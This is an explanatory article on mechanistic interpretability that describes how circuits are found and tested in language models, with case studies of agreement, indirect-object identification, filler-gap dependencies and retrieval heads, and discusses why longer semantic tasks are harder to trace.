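# Why circuit discovery is harder for long-span semantic tasks than for short syntactic ones in language models

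## How a circuit is found and tested

Circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding the small set of internal components that produces a language model's behavior on a particular task. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a trained neural network carries out. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Circuit discovery traces one narrow pattern in those scores back to particular parts of the network.

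Researchers have found detailed circuits for short syntactic prompts, but their results for longer passages that depend on meaning are thinner and harder to interpret. After "The key to the cabinet", a competent model prefers "is" to "are", and changing "key" to "keys" flips the preference. The prompt has five tokens, and the answer depends on one of them, which is always in the same position. In a longer passage, Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, Ben moves them to a shelf while she is away, and Anna comes home and looks for them in the... The right continuation is "drawer", because Anna believes the keys are there. Working this out requires information from several clauses, including the one about her absence.

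A short syntactic task has prompts of a dozen or so tokens, built on a fixed template, and a rule of grammar determines the answer. In a long-span semantic task, the answer depends on what several clauses or sentences mean together. Indirect-object identification, a much-studied task, fits neither description well. A typical prompt is "After Mary and John sat down in the café, John gave a menu to", which the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this task through GPT-2 small. The task is usually grouped with grammatical agreement because its prompts are short and rigid, but the rule the paper proposes concerns repetition more than grammar. Under this rule, the model collects the names, drops any that has occurred twice, and outputs the one left over.

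Tasks that span more text also tend to depend more on meaning, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes circuit discovery difficult. In *Discursive Circuits*, a study of the logical links between clauses, Miao and Kan (2025) cite both longer contexts and more complex reasoning as reasons why existing methods do not carry over directly. They give these reasons to motivate their design and did not test them. Judging their claim requires knowing how the standard procedure works.

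### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream, which starts out as a numerical code for the token itself. Each layer then adds to it. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer $i$ as

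$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention heads and $m$ that of the MLP block. Because components only add, whatever a head writes in layer 2 remains available to a component in layer 10.

Researchers can treat the model as a graph. Each attention head or MLP block is a node, and an edge runs from every node to every later node that can read its output. A circuit is a subgraph, a selection of nodes and edges thought to perform one task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges even in GPT-2 small, which has only 12 layers.

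Researchers choose how large a node is. They can split MLP blocks into single neurons or into features, which are directions in the activations that a separate learning procedure finds. The models examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) had between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, compared with 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. Researchers also choose whether the same head at two token positions counts as one node or two, which matters little in a five-token prompt but a good deal in a passage.

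### From a prompt pair to a ranked list of edges

The procedure starts with a clean prompt and a counterfactual prompt that differs from it in one respect and calls for a different answer. For subject-verb agreement, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, pair "The key to the cabinet" with "The keys to the cabinet". The choice of counterfactual determines which task the circuit is found for. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that if the counterfactual for the Mary-and-John sentence swaps in a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one rather than producing the right name.

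Researchers then choose a number to track, usually the logit difference, which is the model's raw score (logit) for the correct answer minus its score for the paired wrong answer. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a general expectation that a verb comes next, cancels out. Yao and colleagues use the difference in log probability, which is equivalent because the normalising term cancels. Hanna and colleagues use the difference in plain probability for agreement, which is not equivalent, so two circuits for the same task may be based on different measures.

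Activation patching then tests a component directly. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, stores the internal values, and runs one prompt again with a single value replaced by its counterpart from the other run. If the logit difference changes a lot, the component matters. What the result shows depends on the direction of the swap. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), putting clean values into the counterfactual run shows which components are enough to restore the behaviour, and putting counterfactual values into the clean run shows which are necessary for it.

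The drawback is cost. Every edge takes its own run of the model, for every prompt pair. Attribution patching avoids this with a linear estimate, and edge attribution patching (EAP), the version that Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced for circuits, scores all edges with two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from a sender $u$ to a receiver $v$,

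$$\Delta m \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v m .$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's activations on the clean and counterfactual prompts, and $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient of the logit difference $m$ at the receiver's input, or how fast $m$ changes when that input changes slightly. In one dimension, if the sender outputs 2 on the clean prompt and −1 on the counterfactual, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect of patching is (−1 − 2) × 0.5 = −1.5.

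A straight-line estimate goes wrong wherever the model's response curves. On a task of completing documentation for Python code, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation between EAP scores and true patching effects ($R^2$ = 0.27), although EAP was on the whole better than its predecessors at recovering circuits that people had already found by hand. Two later versions change the gradient term:

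- EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points (five in their experiments) on the straight line between the two prompts' token embeddings, so that a flat spot at the clean prompt no longer hides an edge.
- RelP, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced, replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a backward pass that treats awkward nonlinear parts such as the attention weights as constants.

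RelP and EAP-IG both improve on ordinary attribution patching, at least on short tasks. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that, for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on indirect-object identification, ordinary attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. On agreement, Hanna and colleagues found that plain EAP returned a wholly unfaithful circuit until it was allowed 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this problem.

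Approximate methods can find better circuits than exact patching does. On indirect-object identification in the model Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Mueller and colleagues measured the gap between circuits and the full model, averaged over many circuit sizes. The gap was 0.49 for exact edge patching, 0.15 for EAP and 0.02 for EAP-IG. Exact patching may have done worse partly because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. They also note that it scores each edge alone, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing thousands together.

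The better methods also disagree with each other. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG and RelP circuits, made of heads and MLP blocks, for the same task and model. The average overlap (shared components divided by all components in either circuit) was 0.23, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of scoring method therefore affected which components were found more than the choice of task did.

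Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the common workflow: score every edge on every example, average the scores over the examples, rank the edges, and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target, generally at least 80% of the full model's behaviour on held-out prompts. The cutoff varies between papers. Hanna and colleagues aim for 85% with 1–2% of the edges. Yao and colleagues, who work with neurons, stop at 50% on two separate tests. Miao and Kan instead take the top 1,000 edges.

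Researchers also differ on whether to rank components by signed or absolute score. A signed ranking keeps only the components that push toward the right answer, while an absolute ranking also keeps those that push against it. Mueller and colleagues consider both approaches legitimate and give each its own metric. They compute each metric over circuit sizes from 0.1% of the edges up to the whole model, so that the comparison doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

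### Testing the circuit

To test a circuit, one runs the model on clean prompts and ablates everything outside it, that is, removes the contribution of every other edge. Hanna and colleagues do this by feeding each non-circuit edge its value from the counterfactual prompt. Others substitute zero, or an average over many prompts. Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

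where $m(C)$ is the logit difference with only the circuit working, $m(\text{full})$ that of the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ that of the empty circuit, with everything ablated. Some studies leave out the baseline and report the plain ratio $m(C)/m(\text{full})$. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the empty circuit −3.0 and the circuit 3.3. The normalised formula gives 6.3/7.0 = 0.90, and the plain ratio gives 3.3/4.0 = 0.83. The gap widens for worse circuits:

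| What is left working | Logit difference | Normalised | Plain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The circuit above | 3.3 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| A circuit with no preference either way | 0.0 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | −3.0 | 0.00 | −0.75 |

The two formulas agree when the empty circuit scores zero, and its score depends on the prompt pair. The empty circuit scores well below zero if the counterfactual reverses the answer, and near zero if it only makes the two answers equally likely.

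Mueller, Hanna, Rai, Arora and their colleagues all use the normalised form. Wang and colleagues use the plain ratio, and their widely cited 87% for the indirect-object circuit is 3.10 divided by 3.56. Miao and Kan use the plain ratio too, and their scores start at a large negative value before any patching. They also test in the opposite direction, patching clean values into the counterfactual run. Percentages from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even when the papers call them all faithfulness.

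Other choices in the test can change the score even more. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit that had scored 87%. They tried ablating edges instead of nodes, substituting values from another prompt instead of averages, and ablating at every token position instead of only those that the circuit leaves out. Depending on the combination, the same circuit scored above 100% or below 0%. They argue that this variation is more than noise, because the ablation partly defines the task. In a toy transformer whose algorithm they knew, one edge carried only the positions of the tokens. Setting it to zero broke the computation, so by that test the edge belonged in the circuit. Replacing it with its value from another prompt changed nothing, because the positions were the same there, so by that test it did not belong.

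A circuit can also score high on faithfulness and still be missing parts. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them to succeed. Either circuit alone passes the faithfulness test, but neither is the whole mechanism. Researchers therefore also test what happens when they disturb the circuit itself. Yao and colleagues define two measures for a set of components. Necessity is the fraction of the original logit difference that disappears when the components' activations are replaced with their averages. Sufficiency is how far the output moves toward the paired prompt's answer when the components are given their activations from that prompt, as a fraction of the full distance between the two prompts' outputs. If the logit difference is 4.0 on the original prompt and −3.0 on the paired prompt, an ablation that leaves 1.0 gives a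 necessity of 3.0/4.0 = 0.75, and a swap that brings the difference to −1.6 gives a sufficiency of 5.6/7.0 = 0.80.

The terms "sufficient" and "necessary" are also used loosely. Li and Subramani call a circuit sufficient when it reproduces the behaviour on its own, which is closer to faithfulness. They call it necessary only to the extent that removing it hurts accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and make-up. This stricter test of necessity is useful because removing any large piece of a network does some damage.

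### What the procedure requires

None of the steps above mentions length or meaning. They do, however, rest on conditions that a five-token template meets almost for free:

- The answer is a single token. The logit difference compares two scores at one position, so a study either picks words that the model stores whole, as Wang and colleagues did with names, or loses models. Mueller and colleagues left the Gemma and Qwen models out of their arithmetic tests because those models split numbers into digits.
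- The two prompts line up token by token. Subtracting $z_u$ from $z'_u$ at the third position makes sense only if the third token plays the same role in both. Yao and colleagues restrict their nouns to single tokens, which keeps "key" and "keys" the same length. Arora and colleagues show that scoring can do without the counterfactual prompt by measuring from zero, but their metric still needs the counterfactual answer.
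- Only one factor changes. Whatever else differs between the prompts also contributes to the scores, and nothing in the arithmetic separates it from the factor under study.
- The model succeeds on the task, and on the counterfactuals too. GPT-2 small gets 92% on indirect-object identification but 3% on grade-school science questions, where there is no competent behaviour to explain. Miao and Kan had to fine-tune GPT-2 medium on their task before looking for circuits, and it still reached only about 80% accuracy.
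- The model solves all the examples in the same way. Averaging the scores presupposes this, and as Rai and colleagues observe, the workflow contains no step that would reveal otherwise.

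## Circuits for subject-verb agreement and indirect-object identification

Subject-verb agreement and indirect-object identification nearly meet all of these conditions, and their circuits are among the most fully described in any language model. Both descriptions still have gaps, even though the prompts are short and the rules are simple. A fair comparison should therefore measure accounts of longer tasks against these partial descriptions rather than against a complete explanation.

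### Agreement in pythia-1b

A model choosing between "is" and "are" has to store the subject's number (singular or plural), carry it to the position just before the verb, and use it to favor one verb form. Yao and colleagues looked for the components behind each step in pythia-1b, a 16-layer model with copies saved throughout its training. They also followed ten versions of the smaller pythia-410m that differ only in random seed.

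The prompts are about people, unlike the paper's illustration, "The key to the cabinet". For example, "The guard near the doctors" is paired with "The guards near the doctors". The team built the prompts from 16 nouns and six prepositions. They made the second noun singular in some prompts and plural in others, so that a model could not succeed by matching the verb to the nearest noun. They searched for the circuit on 400 pairs and tested it on another 192.

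Pythia-1b learned the task early. It chose the right verb for both prompts in 99.0% of pairs after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and in 94.8% at the end of training. However, the components responsible kept changing. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons at the subject's position with RelP and counted how many of the top neurons they needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. They also tested every attention head at the final position. Each head's score below is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

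| Training step | Neurons needed at the subject | Leading head | Head's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | Layer 15, head 7 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 83 | Layer 15, head 7 | 51% |
| 8,000 | 42 | Layer 15, head 7 | 43% |
| 18,000 | 21 | Layer 13, head 7 | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | Layer 13, head 7 | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | Layer 13, head 7 | 67% |

The number of neurons fell steeply but unevenly, and the counts are interpolated estimates. Most of the neurons that mattered late in training had also mattered earlier, and 18 of the 21 in the set at step 18,000 were still in it at the end. To find which heads the neurons worked through, the team blocked one head at a time and measured how much of each neuron's effect disappeared. Early in training, the effect passed mainly through the layer 15 head, but by the end most of the neurons worked through the one in layer 13.

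The ten smaller models followed a similar course, needing 345 to 766 neurons at step 2,000. By the end of training, eight needed only 6 to 58. In the other two, training loss had jumped suddenly, and the neuron counts rose sharply at the same points. One of these two still needed 255 neurons when training stopped. The leading head changed in six of the ten models. A circuit therefore describes one model at one stage of its training, even when the behaviour has long been stable.

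For the finished pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues put together a smaller circuit partly by hand. They took high-ranking neurons from RelP, added a few that another method had singled out, and then dropped three that made little difference. That left 18 neurons and one attention head, which work in this order:

1. Ten neurons at the subject's position, in layers 1 to 12, respond to plural nouns. They stay near zero both for singular nouns and for words that are not nouns, so singular is in effect the default.
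2. Head 7 in layer 13 carries the signal to the final position.
3. Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 then act on the verb. Three favour the right form and five push against it. Ablating those five raises the logit difference by about 25%.

The signal that the head carries is almost entirely one-dimensional. The head's output, before the model adds it to the residual stream, is a vector $x$ of 256 numbers. Yao and colleagues used a training procedure called distributed alignment search to find a single direction $v$, of length 1, such that swapping values along it between the paired prompts changes the verb. They then replaced only the part of $x$ that lies along this direction with its value in the average output $\bar{x}$:

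$$x' = x + \big(\langle \bar{x}, v\rangle - \langle x, v\rangle\big)\,v .$$

The angle brackets give a vector's component along $v$. Replacing only this component, with the other 255 dimensions unchanged, removed 71% of the logit difference, slightly more than replacing the head's whole output did (67%). Averaging the other 255 dimensions and leaving this one unchanged raised the logit difference by about 4%.

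Ablating the whole circuit cuts the logit difference from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Replacing the circuit's values with those from the paired prompt moves the difference to −2.29, compared with −3.48 for the paired prompt itself, so sufficiency is 83%. The team repeated both tests with the same head and every neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons as in the circuit. Necessity rose only to 83% and sufficiency to 88%.

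Yao and colleagues do not regard this as the complete mechanism. A second head, in layer 15, also carries some of the number signal, as do neurons at the preposition. By the end of training, the layer 13 head also reads from the preposition, with about half the effect of reading from the subject. Some information about the subject therefore reaches the verb through the preposition, even in a prompt this short.

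The circuit also leaves out the first MLP block (layer 0), because ablating it at the subject's position badly damaged the model's predictions. The authors suspect that this block constructs the number signal. If so, the 18 neurons and the head account for how the model strengthens, moves and uses the signal, but not for where it comes from. The circuit carries over to most of the other sentence types they tried, though poorly to sentences with an adverb just before the verb.

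### Agreement in other models and languages

Arora and colleagues found that a small share of neurons is also enough for subject-verb agreement in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their benchmark has four kinds of sentence. In the simplest, the verb directly follows the subject ("The parents"). In two others, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separates them. In the last, the verb belongs inside the relative clause, so "The athlete that the managers" should continue with "like". For each kind, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs and tested the top-ranked ones on 40 new pairs.

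Averaged over the four kinds, a circuit of about 200 neurons kept nearly all of the model's preference, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of it. The circuit is this small partly because its nodes are the neurons inside each MLP block. When Arora and colleagues used the dimensions of each block's output as nodes instead, their circuits were about 100 times larger.

The neuron counts for Llama and pythia-1b are not comparable enough to show that Llama needs ten times as many. The Llama circuits reproduce almost the whole behaviour, while the pythia circuit captures about four-fifths of it along one chosen route. The Llama count also covers only MLP neurons and omits the attention heads that must carry the subject's number to the verb. The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get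 above 80% faithfulness.

An earlier study, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024), had already traced the number signal to a single head in Google's Gemma 2B, a model from another family. Activation patching identified head 7 in layer 13 for both English and Spanish sentences. (The head in pythia-1b has the same layer and head numbers by coincidence, since the two models have separate weights.) The Gemma head's outputs for singular and plural subjects separated cleanly along one direction. One neuron in the same layer's MLP block read that signal and pushed toward plural verbs when its activation was positive and toward singular verbs when it was negative.

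Ferrando and Costa-jussà then tested whether the two languages share the signal. When they added the direction from the English sentences to the head's output on Spanish ones, the model switched from singular to plural verbs. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. They found a comparable head in both Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the Spanish preference only for plural subjects. They used patching and steering to find important components, not to test whether a circuit could do the task alone.

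Across more languages, the sharing is partial. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied 29 languages and five model families in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*. Within each model, they scored every attention head by activation patching, then measured how strongly the scores correlated between languages. Pairs of languages whose verbs change with the subject had much more similar scores than pairs where only one language's verbs do. English fell in between. It was closer to the first group in the third person singular, where its verbs take an "-s", than elsewhere.

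This qualifies the result from Gemma but doesn't overturn it. Gidi and colleagues compared the locations of important heads but not the signals in them, and they left out MLP blocks. Their prompts were also more artificial than ordinary sentences. Each began with a statement that a given verb was being conjugated in the present tense, followed by a pronoun. They kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the last token, and only prompts that the model completed correctly. After this filtering, five of the original 34 languages had too few prompts left.

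Subject-verb agreement sometimes requires a large circuit. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) found 12 attention heads in GPT-2 small that came close to the full model's accuracy on singular names such as "Alice" (65% against 70%). For plural subjects such as "Alice and Bob", a circuit of 23 heads got 53%, little better than guessing, while the full model got 88%. For prompts that combined plurals with negation, past tense and other changes, the circuit grew to 125 of the model's 144 heads and still fell short of the full model.

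These results come from a small study with a simple greedy search, and Africa warns against reading much into the weak circuits. The search may have missed heads that matter only in combination, and MLP blocks may hold some of the information. Another difference from the Pythia prompts could also matter, which is that "guards" is a plural word, while "Alice and Bob" is plural only because of how three words combine and is longer than its singular counterpart.

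### Indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to detect that John has already appeared and output the other name. Wang and colleagues generated prompts like this from 15 sentence templates and 100 first names. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Other papers report lower accuracy on their own prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, reports 79.7%.

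Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards with path patching. This technique replaces one head's output with its value on another prompt, but only along the direct routes to chosen later components, while the other heads stay fixed. For the other prompt, they kept the sentence and put in three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. They first looked for heads that directly change the final scores, then for heads that influence those, and so on back to the names. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

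| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and mark the name as repeated |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and provide the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from John |
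| Name movers | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Do more of the copying when the name movers are missing |

The name movers affect the model's prediction most directly. On average they place 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and they copy whatever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed names through these heads' weights, the same name came out among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

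Without the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject), the name movers would copy John as readily as Mary. Where an attention head reads depends on how well a query, computed at its current position, matches the key at each earlier position. The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries so that they match John less well. They use two signals, one identifying the repeated name and one indicating where it first occurred.

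Wang and colleagues separated the signals by patching in S-inhibition outputs from prompts where only one of them was correct. The resulting logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}} .$$

Here $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 when the position signal is unchanged and −1 when it points to the other name. The name signal $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With the original position signal and an unrelated name, the formula predicts 2.31, and the measured value was 2.45. With both signals reversed, it predicts −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The model's output then favored John about as strongly as it had favored Mary.

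The circuit therefore relies more on John's position than on the name itself. The position appears to be relative, since adding words at the beginning of the sentence made no difference. This kind of pointer is enough when a sentence has two names and repeats only one.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads changed their output to compensate. The researchers added the eight with the largest effects to the circuit, but only four closely resemble the original name movers. The rest attend to both names or mainly to John. It is unclear why the model compensates, though the researchers suggest it may have learned to do so because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

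### Gaps in the indirect-object circuit

The circuit's best-known score is 87% faithfulness, but by this measure alone, a circuit with half as many heads is a better explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested a 13-head version that left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away.

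The larger circuit was designed to do better on completeness. This test removes the same set of heads, $K$, from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, and compares the average logit differences $F$ that remain:

$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right| .$$

If the circuit contains everything relevant, its logit difference should stay close to the full model's when any set of heads $K$ is removed from both. The 26-head circuit passed this test for random sets and for whole classes of heads, where the 13-head version failed. Wang and colleagues then searched for sets that would maximize the gap, and found some that produced one of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and they could not say what the sets had in common. Under this search, the 26-head circuit did about as badly as the 13-head version.

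The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks, since it contains only attention heads. Ablating any single MLP block after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them together turned the logit difference negative, to −1.1, so the model needs them in a way the circuit does not describe. Miller and colleagues also note that Wang and colleagues describe the circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating whole nodes.

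The explanation did yield a correct prediction. If the model detects the subject by its repetition, repeating the other name should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John, the subject, instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase.

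But when both names occur twice, the proposed rule leaves it unclear which one the circuit should suppress, as *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out. In the same experiment, GPT-2 small still ranked the correct name higher about three times in four, so it must be using something that the rule leaves out. Later work has found signs of more than one circuit behind this task.

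The circuit also fails to account for most of the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether the circuit picks the same name as GPT-2 small on each prompt. With the rest of the model's activations set to their averages, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit gave the correct answer. Circuits from automated methods reproduced between 11% and 42% of the errors under the same kind of ablation.

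Zhang and colleagues added 63 attention heads at particular positions, and the circuit then reproduced most of the model's errors that it had missed. On new prompts, its agreement with the model's errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Some of the added heads affect how the name movers search for a name, and others affect how easily they find one. Errors are rare on this task (225 in a test set of 26,000 prompts), so a circuit can have an excellent average score and still miss what causes them.

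### How the two tasks fit the method

In both tasks, changing one word of the prompt changes the correct answer. Changing "guard" to "guards" changes the correct verb, and changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the correct answer "John". For most of their work, however, Wang and colleagues changed all three names at once, which removes the repetition but keeps the grammar. This looser contrast was still usable because the answer depends only on which name occurs twice.

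Token positions vary even among these templated prompts, because "in front of" takes up more tokens than "near" and the 15 indirect-object templates put the names in different places. Both teams therefore labelled positions by role, such as the subject, the end of the preposition or the second mention of a name. Wang and colleagues also computed average activations only over prompts from the same template. Role labels are easy to assign when a sentence has half a dozen roles and each important one belongs to a single token.

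Requiring each answer and key word to be a single token limits which models researchers can use, as well as which words. Ferrando and Costa-jussà chose Gemma partly because its 256,000-token vocabulary includes many whole Spanish words, but they still had to discard the words it splits into several tokens.

In both cases the researchers also knew a rule before they began. Wang and colleagues picked their task partly because a short, understandable procedure solves it. Yao and colleagues set out the three steps of agreement in advance, so they knew to concentrate on the subject and the final position. The rule also guided the manual work of choosing which neurons to add or prune, grouping heads into classes, and designing prompts in which one signal was right and the other wrong. Arora and colleagues relied much less on judgement because they simply kept the top-ranked neurons. Their main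 result for agreement is therefore a count of neurons and a score, not an account of what each neuron does.

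## Separating length, meaning and number of steps

The story about Anna's keys differs from these two tasks in length, in how much the answer depends on meaning, and in the number of steps. Steps are the facts or relations that the model must combine to reach the answer. Agreement takes one, while naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas takes two. Some experiments change fewer of these three properties at once.

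### Agreement in longer and more complex sentences

Yao and colleagues found their circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head using sentences like "The guard near the doctors". They then tested the same circuit on other kinds of sentence without searching for a new one. For natural text, they took the openings of 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and wrote a counterpart to each by hand, with the subject switched from singular to plural or vice versa.

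| Sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (original) | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The tactics employed by the Anzac Mounted Division | 73% | 82% |

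The relative clauses are hardly longer than the prepositional phrase, so they test a change of structure more than a change of distance. A few of the WikiText sentences have a longer gap, with about a dozen words between subject and verb. But the scores are averages over all 80 sentences, so they don't show whether the circuit weakens as the gap grows.

The circuit's lowest scores came from the shortest sentences, where the verb directly follows the subject. These sentences were also a poor source of replacement values. Yao and colleagues ran the model on a prepositional-phrase prompt, but replaced the circuit's values with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. Values from a relative-clause sentence moved the output at least 95% of the way to the other verb, while values from the shortest sentences moved it only 59% of the way.

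Yao and colleagues also lengthened the original prompts. Adding two adjectives before the second noun ("The guard near the respected senior doctors") gave a sufficiency of 88%, up from 83% for the original prompts. Opening the sentence with a phrase such as "At the office" gave 85%. But adding a single adverb before the verb ("The guard near the doctors often") cut sufficiency to 42%, and the model still slightly preferred the original verb after the swap. They suggest that the circuit's last eight neurons, which act on the verb, may work only directly after a noun phrase. In these tests, the kind of word just before the verb mattered more than the number of words between the subject and the verb.

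### Filler-gap dependencies

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes several words earlier. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. A model that tracks the filler should predict that the sentence will end after "liked". After "I know that the man liked", it should predict an object such as "him".

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, studied seven constructions of this kind in three Pythia models. They used distributed alignment search, which also located the number signal in pythia-1b's attention head. At every layer and each position from the filler onward, they trained a single direction to make the model treat a sentence without a filler as if it had one. Directions trained on some constructions also worked on others, and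 worked much better on them than on control tasks such as subject-verb agreement.

Boguraev and colleagues then took directions trained on one-clause sentences and applied them to two-clause versions of the same constructions, such as "I know who the woman said that the man liked". The directions worked at the filler and the next two words. Their effect dropped at the first verb, then gradually recovered and was clearly above chance again at the final verb. They attribute the drop to the model processing words in order, since nothing before the first verb shows that a second clause is coming.

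Overall, they conclude that transfer between clauses is not strong. Directions trained on the two-clause sentences themselves did work on those sentences, so longer sentences don't necessarily lack a compact signal, but a different direction worked in the middle of the sentence. Distance was not the only difference, because the second clause also introduced a different kind of verb, one that can introduce a clause. The experiment looked for one direction at a time, so it doesn't measure how many components the longer sentences need.

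Meaning also affected the results on this supposedly syntactic task. Transfer was stronger when both sentences were about people or both about things, a distinction that standard accounts of these constructions treat as irrelevant to their structure. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, applied the same method to a much smaller model trained on about as many words as a child hears by age 12. They also report mechanisms that are shared between constructions but sensitive to the particular words.

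### Copying from thousands of tokens back

Some attention heads, called retrieval heads, work over far greater distances. They find needed text earlier in the context and copy it into the answer. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes the usual way to detect them, which is to hide a short answer (the "needle") among irrelevant passages (the "haystack") and ask the model for it. A head scores each time its strongest attention falls on the same token that the model is about to output. *DySCO* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with discovering these heads and reports that they make up under 5% of a model's heads.

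*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) found somewhat higher shares of retrieval heads, from 4.1% to 8.5%, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The needle was a sentence giving a secret passphrase of five random characters, placed at various points in text from old books. Bayram counted a head as a retrieval head if its strongest attention at the position where the answer begins fell on the needle in more than 10% of the samples.

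In OLMo-2, 87 of the 1,024 heads met this criterion. Setting their outputs to zero cut the model's accuracy from 100% to zero at context lengths of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Zeroing 87 randomly chosen other heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5, zeroing 58 retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 58%, and zeroing random heads again had no effect. The damage may be less abrupt than it looks, because the scoring counts one wrong character as a complete failure.

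A small share of the heads is therefore necessary for copying across thousands of tokens. But that share is 87 heads, while a single head carries most of the number signal in pythia-1b. The experiment does not establish whether the 87 heads are sufficient for copying, or what directs their attention to the passphrase.

The list of heads also depends on how researchers look for them. When Bayram used a stricter test of copying, the two lists overlapped by only 22% for Qwen2.5 and by 47% for OLMo-2. The share of heads is not a fixed property of the task either. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compares models that differ only in whether they have many narrow heads or fewer wide ones. The models with fewer, wider heads were better at retrieval. They had about as many retrieval heads as the others, so retrieval heads made up a larger share of their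 total.

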